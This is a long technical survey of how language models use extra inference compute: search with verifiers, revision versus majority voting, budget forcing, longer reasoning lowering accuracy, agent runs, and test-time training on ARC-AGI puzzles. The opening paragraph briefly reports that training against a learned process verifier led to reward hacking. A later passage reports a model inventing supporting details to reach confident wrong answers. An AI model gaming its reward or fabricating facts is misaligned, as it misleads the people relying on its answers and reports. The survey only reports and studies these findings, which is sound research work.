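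DeepSeek's account of its failed experiments, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is probably the best-known case against tree search. The company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Training a model against a learned process verifier also led to reward hacking. With MCTS, the number of possible continuations was far larger than in chess, and limiting them left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. But these experiments were attempts to improve a model through training, so they are better evidence about how to train a reasoning model than about how to use inference compute. DeepSeek accepts that process verifiers can help rank answers or guide a search, and that MCTS can raise accuracy at inference.

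Reasoning models' partial solutions are also harder to judge because their long chains of thought often contain mistakes that the model later corrects. A verifier that prunes every error would discard solutions that would have reached the right answer.

### Spending more only on difficult steps

In *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the model writes one candidate for the next step at a time, so branches don't compete. The method accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the verifier's score. A stricter version accepts it only if the score reaches a threshold such as 0.99. After a rejection, the model tries again, up to 32 times. If every attempt fails, the method can go back one step, start over, accept the best rejected candidate or give up. Going back one step gave the best trade-off between accuracy and compute.

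If candidates for a given step pass with an average probability $a$, that step takes $1/a$ attempts on average. A routine step that passes 90% of the time takes about 1.1 attempts, and a difficult one that passes 10% of the time takes ten. In one example, the solver had to add 2, 5/3 and 1. Its first two attempts both gave 4, and the verifier scored them 0.11 and 0.06. The third gave the correct sum, 14/3, and passed with a score of 0.95. All the earlier steps had passed on the first attempt, so the method spent extra compute only on the faulty addition.

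With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, LATTS needed about a tenth as many tokens as beam search to reach 50% accuracy, and about a fiftieth as many to match beam search's best result. LATTS can preserve variety by producing several solutions independently, then combining them with a weighted vote. On MATH, strict thresholds worked best for a single solution, but looser ones worked better when many solutions were combined. On the harder AIME problems, the strictest threshold worked best regardless of how many solutions were combined.

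The token counts again leave out the verifier, which had 7 billion parameters. Beam search called it about 80 times per problem, against 20 for LATTS at a similar number of tokens, so LATTS's lead over beam search should hold when the verifier is counted. The comparison with plain voting changes much more, because the verifier multiplies the compute for LATTS by about eight if it reads every token once.

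Anyone who can run a 7-billion-parameter verifier can also run a solver of that size. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 87.0% on MATH with a plain vote among eight answers. Pairing a tiny solver with a much larger verifier is therefore often a poor way to get right answers, even though it is useful for showing that search works.

### Elapsed time

Parallel samples can be generated independently until the final choice. In beam search, no candidate can continue until the longest step in the round is finished and the verifier has scored the candidates. If four steps run to 60, 80, 100 and 160 tokens, the round takes as long as writing 160 tokens, although the average is 100. With the same spread in every round, the search takes about 60% longer than writing four answers of average length in parallel. Basic MCTS is slower still because each round depends on the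 results of the last, so 32 rollouts in sequence can take many times as long as 32 parallel answers.

LATTS also works in sequence, but it can write several attempts at a step together. With a threshold of 0.99 and groups of eight, it averaged fewer than two batches per step when it accepted the best rejected attempt after a failure. This shortens the wait but uses more tokens, since the model writes the whole group even if the first attempt would have passed. Search has one speed advantage, because a server with suitable software can reuse its stored work on openings that several partial solutions share.

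### Exact feedback at each step

Pruning is safe when the check is what Hariri and colleagues call sound, meaning that failing it proves no continuation can succeed. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites a nearly fourfold saving from tree search over parallel sampling in the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. The original search relied on a language model's judgement, but the game also allows a sound check. Starting from 2, 3, 4 and 5, multiplying 2 by 5 leaves 3, 4 and 10. A program can try every combination of these, find that none makes 24, and discard the branch. Adding 4 and 5 instead leaves 2, 3 and 9, and the program would keep that branch because 2 × (3 + 9) = 24.

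Formal proof offers a similar check on a much larger scale. The proof assistant Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched over Lean steps and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although it also trained on variations of the problems during the contest. Lean doesn't check whether a valid step leads towards a proof, so the search still needs a learned estimate to choose which branch to explore next. If the search uses the estimate only to set the order and keeps the other valid branches for later, a bad estimate slows the search but doesn't rule out finding the proof. Sampling whole proofs remains a serious alternative even when each step can be checked, as in DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), which writes complete Lean proofs without a step-by-step tree search at inference.

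Sakana AI's *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) applies search to tasks where feedback comes only after a whole attempt, such as writing a program that is then run against tests. In its adaptive branching version of MCTS, each node of the tree is a complete answer. At every node, the search chooses whether the model should refine an existing answer using its feedback or write a new one. It estimates each option's likely score from earlier results, draws a random value from each estimate, and takes the option with the highest value. Options with few results have wide estimates, so the search still tries them occasionally. On coding and engineering tasks, this method beat both repeated sampling and standard MCTS. The comparison measured compute by the number of answers generated, which slightly favours refinement because it leaves out the compute used to read the earlier answer and its feedback.

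## When does revising an answer beat drawing a new one?

A new sample tends to repeat the model's usual mistakes because the model gets the same question and no new information. A revision starts from an existing answer and may fix its mistakes, but it may also make a correct answer wrong.

Three kinds of sequential scaling are easily confused: revising a finished answer, forcing a model to continue its chain of thought (budget forcing), and the long chains of thought that reasoning models write unprompted. Evidence about one often doesn't apply to the others.

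### The break-even point

Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability $p$. Revision corrects a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)c$$

so revision helps only if $(1-p)c > ps$. For a model that is right 70% of the time, that means $0.3c > 0.7s$. If it spoils 10% of its right answers, it loses 7 points, and it has to correct more than 23% of its wrong answers to come out ahead. The hurdle rises with accuracy. At 95%, spoiling 1% of the right answers cancels out correcting 19% of the wrong ones.

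Revision also has to beat other uses of the same compute. A common method uses three model calls to write an answer, critique it and write a new one. Three calls could instead produce three answers for a majority vote. If every question has two possible answers and each try is independently right 70% of the time, the vote is right $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78.4\%$ of the time.

| Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers to correct, to break even | Wrong answers to correct, to match the vote |
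|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 28% |
| 5% | 12% | 40% |
| 10% | 23% | 51% |
| 20% | 47% | 75% |

The last column is only an example. If the model gets the same 70% of questions right on every try, voting doesn't improve accuracy, so to match voting, revision only has to correct as many answers as it spoils.

### Self-correction in 2023

In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), one model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it using the feedback, and the cycle can repeat. The method needs no training and no outside help. On CommonGen-Hard, where the model must write text that includes a list of given concepts, Madaan and colleagues reported a rise from 44% to 67% with seven calls.

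Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision on reasoning questions with no outside feedback. The models had to decide for themselves whether to keep their first answers. Accuracy, in percent, mostly fell:

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | One revision | Two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
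| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, many wrong options look plausible, and asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer may have pushed it towards one of them. The evidence of harm is weaker for GPT-4-Turbo, which answered only 200 questions per benchmark. On GSM8K, it got three fewer questions right after two revisions, and only one fewer with a different feedback prompt.

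Earlier studies had found gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the model never revised it, which sets $s$ to zero. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Guessing could have produced most of that gain. Each question has five options, so two different random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the errors and bring accuracy to about 88%.

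Self-Refine's gain on CommonGen-Hard had a different cause. Its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and revising the result with the Self-Refine prompts lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Training a model to revise

Nobody had trained these models to revise. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach revision. Its first stage rewards better second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewards correct answers on both attempts, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

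Before Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained to revise its answers, revision lowered its accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%, correcting 4.6% of all answers and spoiling 15.8%. After training, revision raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%, correcting 5.8% and spoiling 1.4%. Most of the improvement in revision therefore came from spoiling fewer right answers. A plain vote between two samples is no more accurate than a single answer, so the trained model gained more by using its second attempt to revise, ignoring the compute used for training.

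### Making a model keep thinking

Budget forcing became well known in early 2025 through s1, a model that Muennighoff and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with a reasoning model's chains of thought. Their software ends the chain of thought at a set limit and makes the model answer. If the model is about to stop sooner, the software adds the word "Wait" and lets it continue. The accuracy of s1 rose with the length of its chain of thought, much as o1's did.

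Wu (July 2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, traced most of that rise to the length limit. The limits for s1 ranged from 500 to 8,000 tokens, and the model rarely needed more than 8,000. Raising the limit therefore mostly let the model finish answers that lower limits had cut off. Wu found similar curves for Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained on long chains of thought.

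Adding "Wait" raised accuracy much less. On AIME 2024, adding it twice raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score from 15.6% to 18.9%, which is three more right answers out of 90. DeepSeek-V3 gained 1.7 points, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing. Most final answers stayed the same, and 87% of DeepSeek-V3's responses after the second "Wait" repeated the previous one word for word.

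Some answers switched between right and wrong. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model answered incorrectly at first, correctly after one "Wait" and incorrectly again after two. The accuracy of s1 itself rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Higher temperatures made the responses more varied but most of the models less accurate. The test is limited because most of these models had already written a complete answer, so adding "Wait" was close to asking for a revision.

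Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose chains of thought grew longer during reinforcement learning as its accuracy rose. We can't tell from that how much the extra length helped either, because the model was also getting better at the problems.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Even trained reasoning models can lose accuracy by thinking longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the questions included irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% on the questions with probabilities and to about 80% on those with code. In their chains of thought, models often considered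 the simple answer and then returned to the distraction.

The researchers either asked for more reasoning or sampled five answers per question without a length instruction and ranked them by length. Some of the largest drops in accuracy appeared between the shorter and longer answers in these rankings. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but there was no such drop when it was asked to reason for longer.

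A model may write more because it is already going wrong, so the ranking can't show that length caused the errors. On logic-grid puzzles, for example, longer answers were less accurate for most of the nine models, yet asking for more reasoning raised the accuracy of several. The drop in Claude Opus 4's counting accuracy appeared with both methods, so it is better evidence that length causes errors.

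Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer.

### Facts that reasoning can't supply

Questions about obscure facts are a more common case. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, September 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on such questions without web access. Most showed no consistent gain from longer reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. Two Gemini 2.5 models did improve with the first increases in budget, but mainly because the smallest budgets had cut off their reasoning.

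Some models also made more errors at higher effort. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose by 25 percentage points. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer the same question at low effort. In one chain of thought, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty by inventing supporting details.

Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of progress with information theory. Let $A$ be the right answer, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ the final reply to a question $c$. If the system can consult only the model, then

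$$I(A;\hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about the other. However long the model reasons, and however many samples or revisions it produces, the reply can't contain more information about the answer than the model does. If $m$ answers are equally likely in advance, the chance of being right is at most

$$\frac{I(A;\hat{p} \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

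If a model is asked for the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data, it has no information for choosing among the 365 possible dates, so its accuracy is at most $\log 2 / \log 365$, or about 12%. This bound is loose, since the real chance of a correct answer is 1 in 365, but no amount of thinking can raise accuracy above it. Maths problems are different because the question usually contains the information needed to work out the answer.

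Giving the model a search tool removes the limit. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, more inference compute raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search. Without search, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens and its accuracy did not improve.

### Revision against voting at matched compute

The strongest claim for revision comes from Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts at each question, with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. The attempts were either independent or written one after another, with an instruction each time to review the earlier reasoning. A vote over the attempts chose the final answer. Revision won in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. With six attempts, the scores in percent were:

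| Model | AIME 2025, revised | AIME 2025, independent | GPQA, revised | GPQA, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0 | 46.7 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7 | 30.0 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 30.0 | 80.3 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 |

The token cap probably explains much of revision's advantage on AIME. An independent attempt has to finish within 4,096 tokens, while a series of six attempts can continue one solution for up to 24,576, so some revisions may have been completing unfinished work. Revision's average lead across all settings fits this explanation, at about 19 points on AIME, where solutions tend to be long, and 4.5 on GPQA.

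The reported results are also inconsistent. With six revisions, GPT-OSS-20B scores 60.0% on AIME 2025 in the main results but no more than 50.0% in a separate comparison of voting rules. Matching the number of tokens written also ignores the compute used to read earlier attempts. If the server doesn't store its work on the earlier text, writing six equally long attempts in sequence requires the model to read 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 attempts.

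The results in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) are harder to explain by truncation. On competitive programming problems, a single answer averaged about 60,000 tokens and was correct about 34% of the time. The researchers then raised the budget to as much as 7.6 million tokens. Sequential refinement beat parallel generation at every budget, although parallel generation took less time. Combining the two worked best and reached about 61%. However, the model had been trained for this kind of work, and its result depended on the training method. With a simpler form of reinforcement learning, it reached only about 51%.

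### Merging several drafts

Voting and best-of-n can return a correct answer only if at least one sample contains it. A model that reads several drafts and writes a new answer can, in principle, be correct even when every draft is wrong. If one draft sets up an equation correctly but makes an arithmetic error, and another sets it up wrong but does the arithmetic correctly, the new answer can use the first draft's setup and the second's arithmetic.

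In multi-agent debate, an early method similar to mixture-of-agents, copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. Huang and colleagues tested it on all of GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5. After two rounds of debate, or nine responses in total, it scored 83.0%. A plain vote among nine responses scored 88.2%, even though matching the number of responses leaves out the compute debate uses to read other answers. Mixture-of-agents beat voting in the comparison described earlier, but its lead was small and the two methods' compute was hard to equalize.

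The case for merging is stronger where answers can't be counted, as with research reports. The main difficulty there is length, since eight runs of 100,000 tokens each total 800,000 tokens, a lot to read at once, and summaries may lose important details. AggAgent, the system in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), gives the merging model tools to look through the runs and open only the parts it needs. It beat every other way of combining runs tested in the paper, across six benchmarks and three models.

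### Agents that can test their work

An agent is a model that works over many turns with tools, such as a program that runs its code. A failed test gives the agent information it didn't have when it wrote the answer. The models in Huang's experiments lacked such information. *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes a system for writing programs with machine-checked proofs, reports that agents that kept revising were extremely efficient at small budgets, but that the best balance between more turns and more independent attempts changed with the total budget.

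McFadyen and colleagues measured both revising answers and drawing new ones on recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In one experiment, a model could keep submitting answers, either with no feedback or after being told whether each one was correct. Another analysis compared one long run with ten independent runs that shared the same token budget. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), HealthBench (medical conversations), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and FrontierMath (advanced maths).

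| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain with feedback | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
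| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

All these figures measure coverage, where one right submission is enough for credit, so resubmitting can't lower them. Scores fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models could run code, they kept right answers once they found them. The large gain with feedback on Humanity's Last Exam has the same weakness as the early self-correction results, because someone asking a real expert question can seldom tell the model whether its answer is right.

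Splitting the token budget into ten short runs helped most on the two benchmarks that need no tools. On the other three, it helped only when the budget was very large, since each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Splitting also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten runs than with one, though the test had only 12 problems.

Dividing a task among cooperating agents can greatly reduce performance when each step depends on the one before. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a Google Research comparison of 180 agent configurations, found that every multi-agent design lowered performance on sequential reasoning tasks, by 39% to 70%. A multi-agent design with central coordination raised performance by 81% on financial analysis, which can be divided into separate parts.

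Long runs eventually lose their advantage too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one side draws $n$ independent attempts and the other draws $m$, the odds that the first side has the best attempt are $n$ to $m$. Drawing ten times as many attempts therefore always gains 400 points, provided that something can pick out the best one. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all of them gained less, so starting new attempts would have been a better use of further tokens.

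*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how serial runs behave. Over a whole benchmark, the success rate rises steadily each time the token budget is multiplied by a given factor, but on each individual task it rises much more sharply. The number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies little between runs on a logarithmic scale, so success is rare below a certain budget and common not far above it. Success rises more gradually with independent attempts that each have the same small chance of succeeding. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of solving a task then takes about 22 times as many attempts.

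To see how this affects the choice, suppose that half of all runs solve a task within a million tokens, and that each standard deviation above or below that median doubles or halves the tokens needed. The table gives the chance that at least one run succeeds.

| Total budget | One run | Two runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 50% | 29% | 0.4% |
| 4 million | 97.7% | 97.5% | 62% |
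| 8 million | 99.87% | 99.95% | 99.1% |

Splitting a budget of a million tokens into ten runs almost always fails, because no run gets far enough to finish. Starting a second run becomes better than continuing the first only somewhere above 4 million tokens, when the first has already used several times as many tokens as the task usually takes.

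## What does training on the test problem buy for its cost?

Test-time training changes the model's weights for the problem at hand, unlike voting, search and revision. Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI puzzles, where the method produced the top 2024 and 2025 contest scores. Reasoning models with fixed weights have since scored much higher on the 2026 contest hardware.

### One puzzle, step by step

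An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce its exact output. The solved pairs make training on the puzzle possible because they are labelled examples of the rule.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used the following procedure in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. A, B and C are the solved pairs.

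1. Hide the output of C and ask the model for it, given A and B. Doing the same with A and with B makes three small puzzles with known answers.
2. Rotate, flip or recolour every grid in a small puzzle in the same way, and shuffle the order of the pairs. Each version is a new training example. The team used at most 250 per puzzle.
3. Train a small set of added weights on these examples for two passes.
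4. Apply several rotations and flips to the real puzzle, let the model predict an output for each version, and undo the transformation on each prediction.
5. Take the three most common predictions within each transformation, then submit the two most common overall.
6. Throw the added weights away and start afresh on the next puzzle.

The added weights in step 3 are a LoRA adapter. The model's own weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and the software adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

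$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, and $A$ is an $r \times d$ matrix. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 128$, $A$ and $B$ together have about 1 million weights, while $W$ has 16.8 million.

Training on a token takes the usual $2P$ operations to read it, plus about $2P$ more to send the error signal back through the network. Full training needs a further $2P$ to compute the weight changes, but training only an adapter avoids nearly all of that. Training also avoids the slow token-by-token writing of a long chain of thought. The whole procedure took Akyürek and colleagues about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one Nvidia A100, or 7 minutes each.

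### What each part contributed in 2024

The team removed the parts one at a time, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 80 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of the example pairs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, without other pairs as context | 18 |
| No transformed copies | 13 |
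| No test-time training | 5 |

(The paper prints 5 and 29 as percentages in one place, but the losses it gives for each part only work if they are counts.)

The transformed copies mattered most, and they can be made only because a rotated puzzle is still a valid puzzle. The shared adapter probably did worse because the puzzles all look alike to the model but have conflicting rules.

On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. That gain includes the effects of the transformed predictions and the vote, so the weight updates don't account for all of it. Applying the procedure to another group's fine-tuned model gave 53.0%, and adding a system that writes programs gave 61.9%. On ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, which the organisers don't publish, the combined system scored only 47.5%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles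 differ more from the training data. They had also tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles.

The method gave smaller gains on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly text-based tasks. With ten solved examples per task, average accuracy was 50.5% when the examples were only in the prompt and 57.8% when the model also trained on them. Some of the largest gains were on matching brackets and ordering adjectives, which follow regular patterns. Accuracy on evaluating logical expressions, which needs step-by-step calculation, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. A shared adapter worked better than separate ones on this benchmark, because the model can distinguish the tasks by their written instructions and training on some tasks helps with others.

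### From the 2024 contest to NVARC

ARC Prize runs its contests on hidden puzzles with a fixed hardware allowance. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading teams on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 were MindsAI, with 55.5% on private puzzles, and the ARChitects, with 53.5%. The ARChitects trained their model further on each puzzle's solved pairs. They then searched for every output grid whose probability stayed above a cut-off, and ranked these grids by the probabilities the model assigned them under several rotations and flips.

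The 2025 contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2. NVARC won, scoring 24.03% on the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. NVARC built on the ARChitects' earlier design. It used a language model of at most 4 billion parameters, a new adapter for each puzzle and a very large set of synthetic training puzzles.

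Under the 2026 rules, an entry has four Nvidia L4 processors for at most 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden puzzles, or 12 processor-minutes per puzzle. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) ran both kinds of solver within this limit and scored them on the 120 semi-private puzzles.

| Model | Trains on each puzzle? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, as released | yes | 29.0% |
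| NVARC, trained further on real puzzles and better scheduled | yes | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | no | 56.7% |

The reasoning models' scores come from single runs, but the gaps here are far larger than the standard deviation of about 2 points across repeated NVARC runs. Qwen3.8-27B initially scored 26.8%, and most of its improvement came from changes to the inference procedure, including giving every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second, and checking a program written by the model against the solved pairs.

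This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test-time training, because the reasoning models are also larger and newer than NVARC's. It does show that someone with 12 minutes of an L4 per puzzle would now do better to run a stronger model for longer than to retrain a weak one. Another way to improve NVARC is to add a solver with different strengths. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined it with a program search that uses no neural network and takes 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. The combination scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, but the released model averages 29.0%, so chance could explain much of the difference.

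### Very small networks

Some researchers have dropped the large pretrained model altogether. Liao and Gu went furthest in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Their network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights on each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. Training looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. A rule that accounts for every pair takes less information to store than a list of all the cells, so training tends to move the network towards the rule. The network then fills in the missing grid. CompressARC solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an Nvidia RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card.

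The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes, updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. In its original form, TRM trains on the training puzzles together with the solved pairs from all the test puzzles, and learns a separate vector for each puzzle variant. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about a rival model, objects that these vectors add over 100 million trained weights, which the 7 million figure omits.

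In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) measured how accuracy changes with more training per puzzle. They trained TRM and VARC, an 18-million-parameter model that treats the grids as images, on each test puzzle separately. The scores are for the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and the times are for one A100.

| Model and starting point | Short training per puzzle | Long training per puzzle |
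|---|---|---|
| VARC, random weights | 26.1% | 34.4% |
| VARC, pretrained | 34.9% | 39.4% |
| TRM, random weights | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| TRM, pretrained | 31.4% | 37.5% |

Short training took about two minutes per puzzle, and long training took 29 minutes for VARC and 23 for TRM. Longer training raised accuracy in every comparison. The median gain was 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM, but longer training used 11 to 15 times as much processor time, so the returns diminish about as steeply as they do for many of the sampling methods. TRM's best score here was well below its original 45%, which suggests that training on all the test puzzles together had helped it. Each result comes from one run, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

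The cheapest models of 2026 train on all the puzzles at once. An earlier post by the same blogger, *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, reported a score of 27.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $2. The blogger's newer model is an ordinary small transformer, the standard design for language models, that also receives each cell's position in the grid and a learned vector for each puzzle. It trains from scratch in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090 and scores 44% on the same puzzles, for 67 cents in total.

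Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a similar design with 75 million parameters. Training it from scratch and answering the puzzles took a little over four hours on an Nvidia H100. At the $4.50 an hour assumed in *Continual-ARC* (2026), that costs about $18, or under 5 cents per puzzle. A version that took 17 minutes scored about 44%. On ARC-AGI-2, the full model scored about 17%, and eight of them together reached 22%. Cognizant reports these results itself, and the ARC-AGI-1 scores are on public puzzles.

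None of these small models has a private score comparable to NVARC's 24%. Their developers train them from scratch on puzzle data, so the models can't have learned the public answers from the web, as a large language model might. But a developer who tries dozens of designs on the public puzzles will tend to keep the ones that happen to suit those puzzles.

### What the cost figures leave out

NVARC's $0.20 covers only the contest run. Its developers had already trained the grid model on 3.26 million augmented samples. Akyürek and colleagues also started with a model they had fine-tuned, on up to about half a million examples (16,000 steps of 32). Some of those examples came from 6,426 puzzle generators written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Preparation like this can take far more compute than the test, and it doesn't always help. When Nguyen and Trinh added 95,993 synthetic puzzles to NVARC's further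 training, the model scored 28.6%, lower than the one trained only on real puzzles.

*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports an even lower price, $0.0007 per puzzle, for a score of 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That price covers 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 but again excludes the cost of training the 150-million-parameter model. The 67-cent figure includes all training costs, so comparing the two is unfair to the model that trains from scratch.

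Dividing 67 cents by 400 puzzles gives less than a fifth of a cent each, but this understates the cost of solving one puzzle alone. The model learns from all 400 at once, and the solved pairs of one puzzle help it with the others. Its developer found that training on each puzzle separately cut the score from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. To have a 44% chance of solving a single new puzzle, someone would have to collect the other puzzles and pay for the whole training run. The blogger accepts this criticism and now gives the total cost instead.

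This is fair, since the test outputs stay hidden and the contest provides all its puzzles together, but it differs from answering questions as they arrive. CompressARC and the experiments by Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck come closer to that, and they use much more processor time per puzzle.

### Training without solved examples

A maths question usually comes without solved examples of the same kind. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, trains the model on its own majority vote instead. The model samples many answers to an unlabelled test question, and TTRL treats the most common one as correct and uses reinforcement learning to make matching answers more likely.

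If the right answer is the most common among the model's samples, TTRL increases its share until a single sample is about as accurate as the original vote. If a wrong answer is the most common, it usually wins the vote, and each win increases its lead. Training can then eliminate the right answer from the samples, which lowers coverage and leaves no right answer for a verifier to select. TTRL can beat the original vote only if training changes which answer is most common, for example because reasoning rewarded on one question also helps with another.

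TTRL is an inefficient use of compute for a question that the model will answer only once. Suppose it samples 64 answers per question in each of ten passes and trains on them all. Full training on an answer takes three times as many operations as writing it, so writing and training on 640 answers takes as much compute as writing 2,560. That is 40 times as much as a plain vote among 64 answers. The training saves compute overall only if the model later gives single answers to similar questions that would otherwise have needed a vote. Each of those questions saves 63 answers, so it takes about 40 of them to make up for the compute spent training on one question.

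TTT-Discover (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single open problem whose solutions a program can score, such as making a piece of code run faster. Only the best solution counts, so a model that usually scores 0.50 but reaches 0.95 once in a hundred tries is more useful than one that scores 0.80 every time. In 500 attempts, the less consistent model has a 99% chance of reaching 0.95 at least once. Ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the consistent model for its higher average, so TTT-Discover's training favours the highest-scoring attempts instead. The natural comparison is with an unchanged model that spends the same total compute on sampling and revising, since an exact score makes it safe to keep the best of a very large number of attempts.

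### When many questions can share an update

Let $U$ be the compute for an update, $s$ the compute for answering a question afterwards, and $s'$ the compute a method without the update needs for the same accuracy. If $n$ questions share the update, it saves compute when

$$n > \frac{U}{s' - s}$$

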